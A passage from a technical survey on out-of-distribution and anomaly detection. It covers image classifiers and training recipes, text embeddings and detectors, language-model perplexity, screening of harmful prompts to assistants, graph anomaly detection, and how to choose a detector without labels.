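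Fi-ImageNet-1k has 655 images, so the margin of error on FPR95 is almost 4 percentage points. The FPR95 results still show that the set is hard, but they are not precise enough to rank the top detectors. The set stands out less by AUROC, where EVA02-L's best score was 0.84, compared with 0.83 on an older set that contained known objects.

#### Does it represent ordinary deployment?

Fi-ImageNet-1k is probably harder than the out-of-distribution images most deployed classifiers receive. It includes only images that people had already mistaken for a known class, and 55% of them show a close relative of the class on their original label. Users of a photo app might upload hard images, such as a photo of a tuba, but they would also upload many that are much easier to detect.

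The classifiers had probably trained on similar mistakes too, because ImageNet's training and validation images came from the same collection process. If the training images contain such errors at the same rate, 1.3%, about 16,000 of the 1.2 million show objects from outside the 1,000 classes. A network trained on tubas labelled "French horn" is unlikely to treat another tuba as unusual. These images belong to new classes but come from the same distribution as the training data, so a detector that measures distance from that data could work correctly and still accept them.

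The set is a reasonable test for an operator who has to distinguish closely related classes, such as edible and poisonous mushrooms. The closest equivalent for the hospital is a new tumour type whose cells look like those in the training data. Pen marks and folded tissue should be easier to detect.

### How the classifier's training changes the result

In their January 2026 study, Krumpl and colleagues tested whether more accurate image classifiers are also better at OOD detection, as many researchers assume. They used 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in training method. They ran 21 detectors on eight OOD sets, which ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

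For models with accuracy up to 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50 training recipe, detection improved as accuracy rose (rank correlation 0.38). Above 76%, it declined slightly (−0.08). The improvement came mainly from models with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network and usually lowers accuracy. The trend below 76% is therefore of little use to an operator choosing between ordinary classifiers.

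The average decline is slight, but individual models differ widely. A model trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each image, had the highest mean AUROC, 0.90, and an accuracy of 77.6%. Zhang and colleagues also found that AugMix helped, raising ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 0.78 to 0.82. The most accurate of the 56 models, at 80.9%, used a recipe called TorchVision 2 and had a mean AUROC of 0.74. The only model with a lower mean AUROC had an accuracy of 55%.

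#### Why modern recipes hurt some scores

TorchVision 2 combines several techniques that make a classifier more accurate. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and label smoothing moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others. The table gives Krumpl and colleagues' results with iNaturalist plant photographs as the OOD set.

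| Training recipe | Accuracy | FPR95, MaxLogit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 31% | 17% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 58% | 40% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 71% | 59% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 78% | 89% |

With the newer recipes, the largest logits of ID images fall into a narrower range that overlaps more with those of OOD images. Label smoothing shows how this can happen. Ordinary training keeps pushing the correct logit further ahead of the others. Now suppose that label smoothing spreads 10% of the target probability evenly over 1,000 classes. The target is then 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others, and the loss is lowest when the gap between their logits is

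$$\log\frac{0.9001}{0.0001} \approx 9.1$$

A wider gap raises the loss, so training does not favor more extreme logits, even for very typical images. This helps accuracy but removes some of the difference in logits that MaxLogit and energy rely on.

The newer training recipes also change the features. TorchVision 2 increases the share of near-zero activations more than a hundredfold, and the difference in activation patterns that ReAct relies on largely disappears. Nearest neighbours and relative Mahalanobis distance don't depend on that difference, and their results were more stable. A small check on four vision transformers, a different type of network, showed the same contrast.

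The results on Fi-ImageNet-1k fit this explanation. Rozumnyi and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained with another modern recipe, and ReAct had an FPR95 of 97% on it, slightly worse than random scores. ASH, the best post-hoc method on ImageNet in the OpenOOD results, had an FPR95 between 94% and 96% on five of the study's eight main classifiers.

Krumpl and colleagues estimated that the type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, the particular pairing of classifier and detector for 21%, and the choice of detector by itself for only 7%. A detector's average score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work with a particular classifier.

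The second-best detector by average rank was GRAM, which compares correlations between activations in several layers with those seen in training. GRAM ranked near the bottom in the OpenOOD results for ImageNet. Part of this difference may come from software, because Krumpl and colleagues used an implementation that follows the original code more closely than OpenOOD's does.

### Checks before trusting a published result

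1. Look through a hundred or so of the OOD images for known classes. If their share is $c$, even a perfect detector will have an FPR95 of about $0.95c$.
2. Find out what data the classifier saw during pretraining. If it included labelled images of the "new" classes, the detector may do worse on classes that the network has never seen.
3. Compare the training recipe with your own, as well as the architecture. If they differ, run the detector on your own classifier with one or two public OOD sets. A post-hoc score usually takes little time to test.
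4. Check which images the researchers used to choose the hyperparameters. If they chose them on the test set, or reported only the best of many detectors for each set, expect a worse result in deployment.
5. Read the near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, and compare each with MSP on the same classifier. An average over both can hide a detector that improves only on the easy sets.
6. Work out the margin of error. For FPR95 on $n$ OOD images, the 95% margin is at most about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 percentage points for 100 images and 3 for 1,000.

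## Methods and results on text, including inputs to language models

Texts vary in length and consist of words, so most of the detectors described so far can't take them as input directly. The usual solution is to convert each text into a fixed-length embedding with a language model, then score the embedding with a standard detector, like a row of a table. The operator needs examples of normal text but doesn't have to train the language model.

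### From a text to one vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each. Pooling turns these into a single vector, often by averaging them. Another option is to keep only the last token's vector, which can reflect everything before it.

Averaging a text's token vectors can remove the difference a detector needs. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose every normal text has one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unusual text has one near (1, −1) and one near (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that receives only the average can't separate them.

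End-to-end detectors train on the normal texts themselves. One of them, DATE, replaces some words in normal texts and trains a network to spot the replacements. A new text gets a high score if many of its words look like replacements. Another, CVDD, learns several vectors that represent the themes of normal text and scores a new text by its average distance from them.

### LUNAR

Nearest neighbours scores an input by a single distance, the one to its $k$-th neighbour. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2021), in *LUNAR*, replaced this fixed rule with a small neural network that uses all $k$ distances:

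1. Find the $k$ normal training examples closest to the input, and list the distances to them.
2. Pass the list through the network, which outputs a score.
3. Train the network to output 0 for normal examples and 1 for artificial anomalies.

Without artificial anomalies, the network could reach a perfect training score by always outputting 0. Some of these anomalies are random points from a region slightly larger than the range of the data, and others are normal examples with noise added to some features.

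If the distances from an input to its three nearest neighbours are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the nearest-neighbour method with $k=3$ gives it a score of 0.9. LUNAR can learn that two close neighbours are enough to classify an input as ordinary, so its results should depend less on $k$. Goodge and colleagues designed it for tabular data, but it also works on embeddings because the network receives only distances.

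### Results on three benchmarks

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared 19 algorithms on eight datasets in *NLP-ADBench*. Three were end-to-end detectors. The other 16 came from pairing each of eight standard detectors with embeddings from BERT, a 2018 language model, and from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They trained every algorithm on 70% of the normal texts, with default hyperparameters, and tested it on the remaining normal texts and all the anomalies. The table gives AUROC for LUNAR and for DATE, the strongest end-to-end detector on most datasets.

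| Dataset | LUNAR, OpenAI embeddings | LUNAR, BERT embeddings | DATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| BBC News | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| N24News | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Emotion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Movie reviews | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Email spam | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SMS spam | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings was the best of the 19 methods on the first five datasets. ECOD with the same embeddings was best on movie reviews, with an AUROC of 0.74. A good embedding was not enough by itself, since Deep SVDD with OpenAI embeddings had an AUROC of only 0.54 on Yelp reviews. DATE was best on both spam datasets, probably because spam contains phone numbers, prices and odd formatting that stand out at the level of individual words.

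*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) paired eight embeddings with eight detectors and left the anomalies, about 3% of each dataset, in the data used for fitting. The table shows the best pair for each dataset. COPOD is a relative of ECOD that also models how columns depend on each other.

| Dataset | Best pair | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Email spam | OpenAI 3-large, COPOD | 0.96 |
| COVID fake news | OpenAI 3-large, nearest neighbours | 0.95 |
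| SMS spam | OpenAI ada-002, ECOD | 0.88 |
| Political fact-checks (LIAR2) | OpenAI ada-002, nearest neighbours | 0.79 |
| Hate speech | OpenAI 3-small, nearest neighbours | 0.64 |
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | OpenAI 3-small, nearest neighbours | 0.56 |

These results come from the best of 64 pairs, chosen using the test labels, so an operator should expect lower scores. OLID had only 21 offensive tweets, too few for an AUROC of 0.56 to be evidence of detection. On email spam, the small open model MiniLM did as well as OpenAI's largest embedding model, with an AUROC of 0.96.

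Nearest neighbours failed badly on SMS spam, with an AUROC of 0.23 on one OpenAI embedding and 0.17 on another. Cao and colleagues found that spam messages form compact clusters. The spam was also in the fitting data, so this is probably the same failure as with the hospital's repeated pen marks. Fitting on an unfiltered inbox would cause it too.

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) is the largest of the three comparisons, covering 33 embeddings, 12 algorithms and 12 datasets. With the best embedding for each dataset, nearest neighbours had the highest mean AUROC (0.907), followed by the one-class SVM (0.897) and an autoencoder (0.895). But finding the best embedding requires labelled anomalies. Averaged over all the embeddings, nearest neighbours fell to 0.777, slightly behind the autoencoder (0.789) and LOF (0.783). A poor embedding can therefore lower AUROC far more than a poor choice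 among these three detectors.

Xiao and Fan also prompted a language model directly, giving it 100 normal texts and having it rate new ones from 0 to 1. Mistral-7B had a mean AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.81 for an autoencoder on embeddings from a model of the same family. The prompt did better on short movie reviews, where negative reviews were the anomalies (0.82 against 0.56). Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, and a current model would probably do better.

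### Predicting untested pairs

For each dataset, Xiao and Fan arranged the AUROCs in a matrix $P$, with a row for each embedding and a column for each detector. On most datasets, the first two singular values made up over 90% of the total, which means that the matrix is close to low rank. In the simplest case, rank one, each entry is the product of a number for the embedding and a number for the detector:

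$$P_{ij} \approx u_i v_j$$

Suppose one detector has an AUROC of 0.90 with embedding A and 0.75 with embedding B, and a second detector has an AUROC of 0.60 with A. The predicted AUROC for the second detector with B is $0.75 \times 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.50$.

To test the idea, the pair hid part of each matrix, chose $u$ and $v$ to fit the remaining entries, and predicted the hidden ones. With half the entries hidden, the mean error was between 2.5% and 7% of the true value, depending on the dataset. With 70% hidden, it was between 5% and 15%. On one dataset, prediction took two seconds, while running all the detectors took 85 minutes.

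This is less useful than it sounds. AUROCs are all positive and often similar, and a matrix with the same number in every cell is already rank one. On the IMDb movie reviews, most pairs have AUROCs near 0.5, so guessing 0.5 every time would also give small errors. An error of 7% on an AUROC of 0.90 is about 0.06, which is larger than the gaps between the leading detectors. Measuring the known entries also requires labelled anomalies from the same dataset, so the method saves computing time but not labels. An operator without labels needs another way to choose a detector, such as asking a language model.

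### Most of the anomalies are ordinary texts

Researchers usually build these datasets by taking a collection with labelled categories and treating one or more categories as anomalous, so few of the datasets contain texts that a reader would find strange. In *NLP-ADBench*, the anomalies in AG News are the stories filed under "World", including a routine report that US stocks should open slightly higher. Of the 12 datasets in *Text-ADBench*, eight treat some subjects as normal and others as anomalous, and two treat positive reviews as normal and negative ones as anomalous. Of the remaining two, one uses emails from unfamiliar senders and the other contains spam.

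A high average on such a benchmark mainly shows that embeddings separate subjects well. This matters to an operator who wants to catch requests on a new subject, such as a tax question sent to a hospital's appointment service. It is weaker evidence about spam detection, which depends on whether the detector is sensitive to odd wording and whether the fitting data already contain similar messages.

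Abuse is even harder to detect, because an abusive tweet can share its subject, vocabulary and length with an acceptable one. Whether a tweet is abusive may depend on sarcasm or on the surrounding conversation, and the embedding of a single tweet doesn't include that conversation. An operator with labelled examples of abuse would probably get better results by training a classifier on them.

### Language models that generate text

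The training distribution of a general assistant is unclear, unlike that of a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers often keep the training data secret, that the data are so broad it is hard to find anything outside them, and that training has several phases with different data. "In-distribution" could refer to the web pages from the first phase or the conversations from a later one.

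An operator can instead define ID as the inputs the service normally receives. A flag then means a request is unusual for this service. The model may still have seen thousands of similar requests in training and may answer this one well.

#### Why low perplexity doesn't mean familiar

A natural score for a text generator is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable its output $y$ is to the model, given the input $x$:

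$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big)$$

Perplexity is 1.1 if the model assigns each of the $T$ tokens a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 if it assigns each a probability of 0.3.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, showed how perplexity can mislead. Their summariser, trained on BBC articles, often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this can have low perplexity even when it has nothing to do with the article, while a good summary of a familiar article can have higher perplexity because there are many good ways to write it. When used to detect articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as out-of-distribution, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing.

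Translation leaves fewer choices of wording, so perplexity should work better there, but the evidence conflicts. Ren and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues each trained a translation model of the same design on the same English–French collection. On texts about information technology, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.34 in the older study and 0.91 in the newer one. The two teams trained their models differently, and the score seems sensitive to such details.

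#### Embedding distances and selective generation

Ren and colleagues also averaged the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the input, or of the output, and computed the Mahalanobis distance to the training texts. The texts aren't divided into classes, so for the relative version of this distance they subtracted the distance to a Gaussian fitted to general web text. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the relative distance had an AUROC of 0.83 for inputs and 0.96 for outputs.

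A model trained on BBC articles can often summarise other newspapers well, so refusing every unfamiliar article would discard good summaries. The team therefore proposed selective generation, in which the system ranks outputs by expected quality and withholds the lowest-ranked. Perplexity predicted quality reasonably well on familiar inputs, but combining it with the embedding distance worked much better when the inputs had shifted.

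AP-OOD, the method of Hofmann and colleagues, avoids plain averaging. It learns several directions $w_j$ and computes a weighted average of the token vectors $z_s$ along each one, with more weight on tokens that point strongly in that direction:

$$a_j(Z) = \sum_s \frac{e^{\beta w_j^\top z_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta w_j^\top z_r}}\; w_j^\top z_s, \qquad d^2(Z) = \sum_j \big(a_j(Z) - a_j(\text{training})\big)^2$$

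Here $Z$ is the text's set of token vectors, and $a_j(\text{training})$ is the same average over all the training tokens. With $\beta = 0$ the weights are equal, and with enough directions the result is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier example, the normal text's tokens have values of 2 and −2 along the direction $w = (1,1)$, and their weighted average with $\beta = 1$ is 1.93. Both of the unusual text's tokens have a value of 0, so their average is 0 and the two texts are now easy to separate.

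On a summariser trained on BBC articles, AP-OOD detected CNN and Daily Mail inputs with an AUROC of 0.97 and an FPR95 of 13%, compared with 0.69 and 92% for the Mahalanobis distance on averaged vectors. On translation, its mean AUROC over eight test sets was at most 0.77, with an FPR95 of 70%. Some of those sets may hardly be OOD, since one is a standard news collection that Ren and colleagues used to measure their model's ordinary translation quality. The models in these experiments are far smaller than current assistants.

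*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each choice of the next token as a classification and adapts OOD scores to detect wrong answers in reasoning tasks. These errors can occur even on familiar questions.

#### Screening requests to an assistant

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones, then used it to flag harmful prompts. The detector embeds each prompt with three models, computes four measures of the prompt's position relative to its neighbours in each embedding space, and passes the 12 resulting numbers to a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture.

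The one-class SVM tested by Ganguly and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.99 on a set of hateful tweets. In *TAD-Bench*, Cao and colleagues used hate speech data from the same collection, and their best result was 0.64. The two studies used different detectors and different normal texts. Cao and colleagues compared hateful tweets with other tweets, while Ganguly and colleagues compared them with instructions written for an assistant. A detector could score high on the test with instructions by recognising tweets, whatever their content.

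Results were much weaker on harmful requests phrased as ordinary questions. AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.73 on two such sets, XSTest and BeaverTails, depending on the set and the final detector. DuoGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, reached 0.84 and 0.85. Two of the detector's four measures compare a prompt with the other prompts in the test batch, so its score could change when requests arrive one at a time.

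An operator can guard against this kind of inflated result by using test texts in the same style as the texts used to fit the detector. If the hospital used a language model to summarise its pathology reports, it could fit a detector to past pathology reports and test it on radiology reports rewritten in the same template. If the detector flags the original radiology reports but not the rewritten ones, it has learned to recognise the template.

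## Methods and results on graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In a graph of payments, each node might be an account with attributes such as its age and balance, and each link a payment between two accounts. A graph neural network computes a vector for every node. Each layer combines the node's vector with those of its neighbours, so after two layers the vector depends on all nodes up to two links away. The network can then classify single nodes, or pool their vectors to classify the whole graph.

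A detector that uses these vectors no longer scores each input separately, so a new payment can change an account's score even if the account's attributes stay the same.

### Three tasks

In outlier node detection, the analyst searches one entire unlabeled graph for nodes that don't fit, such as fraudulent accounts. In node-level OOD detection, a classifier has learned to label nodes, and the detector should flag nodes from a different distribution, often from classes absent from the classifier's training data. In graph-level detection, each input is a whole graph, such as a molecule or one of the crystals in *MOOD*, and the detector compares it with a collection of normal graphs.

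A common test for unseen classes does not fully match deployments where new kinds of nodes appear after training. In the version that *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses, researchers hide the labels of some classes during training but leave the nodes in the graph, so the network has already processed the attributes and links of the nodes it should later flag.

### Why links matter

A tabular detector can find an account with an impossible age, because the account's attributes alone make it unusual. Other anomalies are visible only in the links between nodes. Members of a fraud ring, for example, may have ordinary accounts but pay each other far more often than members of other groups do. A node can also be unusual only because its attributes don't match those of its neighbours. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection*, give the example of a football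 player whose contacts are all music teachers.

*BOND* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for outlier nodes, defines structural outliers as densely connected groups and contextual outliers as nodes that differ from their neighbours. These definitions vary between papers. Huang and colleagues define a structural outlier as a node with links to several unrelated communities.

### Rebuilding attributes and links

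DOMINANT, a detector from 2019, extends the autoencoder to graphs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2021) describes its three parts:

1. An encoder, which is a graph neural network, computes a short vector $z_i$ for each node.
2. An attribute decoder tries to rebuild the node's attributes $x_i$ from these vectors.
3. A structure decoder predicts a link between nodes $i$ and $j$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-z_i^\top z_j})$.

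The score is a weighted sum of the two errors:

$$s(i) = \alpha\,\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert a_i - \hat{a}_i \rVert$$

Here $a_i$ is a row of zeros and ones that records the node's links, and $\hat{x}_i$ and $\hat{a}_i$ are the decoders' outputs. If two nodes have the vectors $(2,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, the structure decoder gives a link between them a probability of 0.12. If the link exists, the entry for it in each node's row has an error of 0.88.

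The weight $\alpha$ determines which kind of anomaly DOMINANT finds. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that DOMINANT's developers used labels to choose it for each dataset, which an operator with no known anomalies can't do. Rebuilding every possible link also takes a lot of memory. For a graph of 3.7 million nodes, the full table of links would have about 14 trillion entries.

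### Averaging scores over neighbours

GNNSafe starts with a classifier of nodes and computes the energy score from its logits. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, then move each node's energy towards the average of its neighbours, $N(i)$:

$$e_i^{(k)} = \alpha\, e_i^{(k-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j^{(k-1)}$$

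The method repeats this step twice, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and requires no further training. It assumes that connected nodes tend to come from similar distributions.

Suppose the hospital treats each cell on a slide as a node and links it to nearby cells. The table shows made-up energies for three cells that are all linked to each other. The detector flags any cell with an energy above −5.5.

| Situation | Before averaging | After one round | After two rounds |
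|---|---|---|---|
| All three cells lie under a tissue fold | −3, −3, −7 | −4, −4, −5 | −4.25, −4.25, −4.5 |
| One unfamiliar cell lies next to two ordinary ones | −3, −9, −9 | −6, −7.5, −7.5 | −6.75, −7.13, −7.13 |

Averaging helps under the fold because the detector also flags the third cell, which it would otherwise have missed. In the second case, averaging makes the detector accept the unfamiliar cell, which it would otherwise have caught. Averaging would also make it accept fraudulent accounts that deal mainly with honest customers.

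The results of Wu and colleagues also depend on how the OOD nodes connect to the others. In one test on Cora, a network of scientific papers and their citations, the OOD nodes came from a separate, randomly generated graph, and averaging raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.88. This is the most favourable case for the method, because the OOD nodes have only each other as neighbours. When the OOD nodes were papers from left-out classes in the same network, AUROC rose only from 0.914 to 0.928. As the number of averaging rounds increased from 1 to 64, AUROC first rose and then fell, because too much averaging makes all the scores alike.

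### Planted and natural outliers

Few public graphs have labels for real anomalies, so researchers often plant some by altering normal nodes. BOND (Liu et al.) compares 14 detectors on three graphs with planted outliers and six with natural ones. It averages each detector's AUROC over a range of hyperparameters, since an operator without labels can't pick the best setting.

| Dataset | Outliers | Number of outliers | Best detector | DOMINANT | Isolation forest |
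|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Planted | 138 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Amazon | Planted | 694 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Flickr | Planted | 4,414 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Weibo | Natural | 868 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Reddit | Natural | 366 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Disney | Natural | 6 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Books | Natural | 28 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Enron | Natural | 5 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
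| DGraph | Natural | 15,509 | 0.61 | Out of memory | 0.61 |

On four of the six graphs with natural outliers, no detector had an AUROC above 0.62. On Reddit, Disney and DGraph, the best detector was LOF or isolation forest, neither of which uses the links. The Disney and Enron results are weak evidence because these graphs contain only six and five outliers, respectively.

Weibo is the exception because its natural outliers resemble planted ones. An outlier's neighbours are more likely to link to each other than a normal node's neighbours are, and the average similarity between a node's attributes and its neighbours' is 0.004 for outliers and 0.993 for normal nodes. On Reddit and DGraph, outliers and normal nodes hardly differ in either respect. Detectors trained with labels reached AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.79 on those two graphs, while the best label-free results across all hyperparameter settings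 tested were 0.60 and 0.62. An operator facing anomalies like these would probably gain more from labelling examples than from trying another label-free detector.

### Current node-level results

*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) introduced NODESAFE, which builds on GNNSafe by constraining its energy scores. Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *What Information Matters?*, compared the two methods with a new one, TIDE. They argue that an ordinary classifier may rely only on a node's attributes or only on its links, so it can be confident about a node with familiar attributes and unfamiliar links.

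TIDE trains the main classifier alongside two helper networks, one that receives only attributes and one that receives only links. The training loss penalises overlap between what the three networks encode, which pushes the main one towards information that depends on attributes and links together. Each network also has an information bottleneck. For the main network, with attributes $X$, links $A$, labels $Y$ and internal vectors $Z$, training maximises

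$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X,A;Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The second term discourages the network from keeping details that don't help it predict the label. After training, the operator discards the helpers and computes GNNSafe's averaged energy from the main network.

| Dataset | OOD nodes | Energy, AUROC | GNNSafe, AUROC | TIDE, AUROC | TIDE, FPR95 |
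|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Constructed | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 20% |
| Citeseer | Constructed | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 31% |
| Pubmed | Constructed | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 13% |
| Amazon | Constructed | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3% |
| Coauthor | Constructed | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 3% |
| Twitch | Users from other regions | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Arxiv | Later papers | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 84% |

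In the first five rows, researchers constructed the OOD nodes by generating new links, mixing the attributes of existing nodes or leaving out classes. Detection was much harder on the two datasets with real shifts. On Twitch, TIDE's bottleneck alone raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.74, and the other penalties raised it to 0.90. Accuracy on ordinary nodes fell by about two percentage points.

On Arxiv, the ID papers date from before 2015 and the OOD papers from after 2017. Wang, Qiu and Huang attribute the weak results to the classifier's low accuracy, about 52% on ordinary papers. The labels may also contribute, since a paper from 2018 can closely resemble one from 2014, and it is not obvious that a detector should flag the later one.

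DeGEM, a detector from 2025, outperformed TIDE on the version of Pubmed with mixed attributes, where its FPR95 was 1.7%, compared with 12.5% for TIDE.

### Whole graphs

*Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents UB-GOLD, a benchmark that compares 18 methods on 35 datasets in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Datasets | Graphs to flag |
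|---|---|---|
| Natural anomalies | 4 | Molecules with unexpected biological activity |
| Unseen class | 11 | One class of a labelled collection, usually the smallest |
| Another dataset | 10 | Graphs from a second collection in the same field |
| Shift within a dataset | 10 | Molecules with a different size, core structure or protein target |

SIGNET had the best average AUROC (0.76) and average rank (3.4). CVTGAD, GOOD-D and OCGTL came next, with average AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.73. No method was best on more than 12 datasets. SIGNET, CVTGAD and GOOD-D all learn to match two views of the same normal graph, and they give a new graph a high score if its views don't match.

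Eight of the methods first convert each graph to a vector and then apply an isolation forest or a one-class SVM. None averaged above 0.62. But UB-GOLD didn't try nearest neighbours on these vectors, so it may underestimate this approach. Some of the eight did very well on particular shifts. On drug molecules split by size, a one-class SVM had an AUROC of 0.92 with counts of local link patterns but 0.23 with learned vectors. Graph size seems to strongly raise or lower many scores.

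The team treated unseen classes from the same dataset as near OOD and graphs from another dataset as far OOD. Most methods trained end to end did better on far OOD than on near OOD. The team also added OOD graphs to the training data, up to 30% of the total, and most methods got worse. OCGTL's performance dropped sharply on a protein dataset, while GLADC's hardly changed on any dataset. Most end-to-end methods used less memory than the two-step ones and reached their best results sooner, though GOOD-D and GraphDE were slow.

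All these scores are upper bounds, because the team chose each method's hyperparameters by its results on the test set.

*Learning to Explore* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds synthetic outliers to GOOD-D. Its method, PGOS, clusters the vectors of normal graphs and uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that searches the sparse regions between clusters. A decoder turns the points the agent visits into artificial graphs, which serve as outliers in training. PGOS had the best average rank on ten pairs of datasets, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.97, and on 15 anomaly datasets, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.97.

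The size of the improvement is uncertain because baseline results differ greatly between studies. With the molecule datasets BZR as ID and COX2 as OOD, Sun and colleagues report 0.95 for PGOS and 0.76 for GOOD-D. In UB-GOLD, GOOD-D scored 0.95 on the same pair. Tuning on the test set may explain part of the difference between the two GOOD-D results.

An operator who can't retrain the network could consider RedOUT (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Redundancy-Aware Test-Time Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*). It leaves a pretrained network's weights unchanged, builds a simplified tree from each test graph and trains a small encoder on the trees. Hou and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.7%.

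### Checking a benchmark with planted anomalies

In BOND, a plain autoencoder that ignores links was best, or tied for best, at finding planted contextual outliers on all three graphs, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.99. This result is odd because these outliers are supposed to be unusual only compared with their neighbours.

Huang and colleagues explain that the usual ways of planting outliers in graphs make them easy to detect. To plant a contextual outlier, researchers usually draw 50 random nodes, find the one whose attributes are farthest from those of the target node, and copy its attributes to the target. This tends to select long attribute vectors. For example, if the target has attributes $(1,0)$ and the candidates are $(1,1)$, $(0,2)$ and $(5,0)$, the method picks $(5,0)$. On four datasets, scoring nodes by the length of their attribute vectors alone detected these outliers with an AUROC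 of nearly 0.98. Planted structural outliers are just as easy to spot because researchers usually connect 15 random nodes to each other, which gives each at least 14 links in networks where the average is below three.

The first check on a node-level benchmark is to score every node by its number of links and the length of its attribute vector. *Three Revisits to Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2024) tests a weighted sum of the two. If such a score does about as well as the published detector, the benchmark gives no reason to prefer the detector. For benchmarks of whole graphs, the number of nodes can be used as the score in a similar check.

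It also helps to read the results for each kind of outlier separately. On Cora, DOMINANT had an AUROC of 0.93 on structural outliers and 0.72 on contextual ones, and no detector in BOND reached 0.85 on both kinds in more than one dataset. If the code is available, readers can rerun the test with smaller groups and fewer candidate nodes. Huang and colleagues weakened the clues this way and found that existing detectors got worse. For a method that averages over neighbours, it is worth checking whether the planted nodes have any links to ordinary ones.

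Finally, it helps to compare the planted outliers with whatever real cases are available. A few dozen confirmed frauds are enough to estimate how often a fraudulent account's neighbours link to each other and how closely its attributes match theirs. If the frauds look like normal accounts in both respects, as on Reddit and DGraph, a good result on planted outliers is little evidence that the detector will find real frauds.

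## Choosing a detector without labelled anomalies

If all the held-out examples are normal, an engineer can't choose a detector the way they would choose a classifier, by picking the one that makes the fewest mistakes on labelled examples. Normal examples can only be used to measure how often a detector raises false alarms, and the engineer already controls that rate through the threshold. If the hospital sets each detector's threshold to flag 2% of ordinary cell images, every detector will flag about 2% of them, including one that scores images at random. The detectors differ in how many strange images they catch, which can't be measured on normal data.

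A detector that wins a published benchmark can fail on other data. In the CLIP tests by Wisell and Sekeh, energy beat Mahalanobis distance on everyday photographs but did worse than guessing on colorectal tissue, where Mahalanobis distance still worked. MCM's AUROC fell from 0.98 on the photographs to 0.31 on the tissue images, with five types of tissue as ID and three others as OOD. Testing on ID tissue images alone could not have revealed the problem.

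### Judging detectors by their own scores

An internal criterion rates a detector without labels, using the detector's scores and sometimes the inputs. It needs a batch that contains some anomalies, so an operator would apply it to unlabelled inputs from deployment rather than to clean training data. Most internal criteria rely on one of three ideas.

**Separation.** A good detector should give a few inputs high scores and the rest low ones, with a clear gap between them. The Xie–Beni index measures this. Let $T$ be the group of inputs with the highest scores, $R$ the rest, $c_T$ and $c_R$ the two groups' mean scores, and $n$ the number of inputs:

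$$\text{XB} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T}(s_j-c_T)^2 + \sum_{j\in R}(s_j-c_R)^2}{n\,(c_T-c_R)^2}$$

A lower index is better. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, with the first two in $T$, give an index of 0.016. But a detector that scores two randomly chosen inputs as 1 and the others as 0 gets a perfect index of zero.

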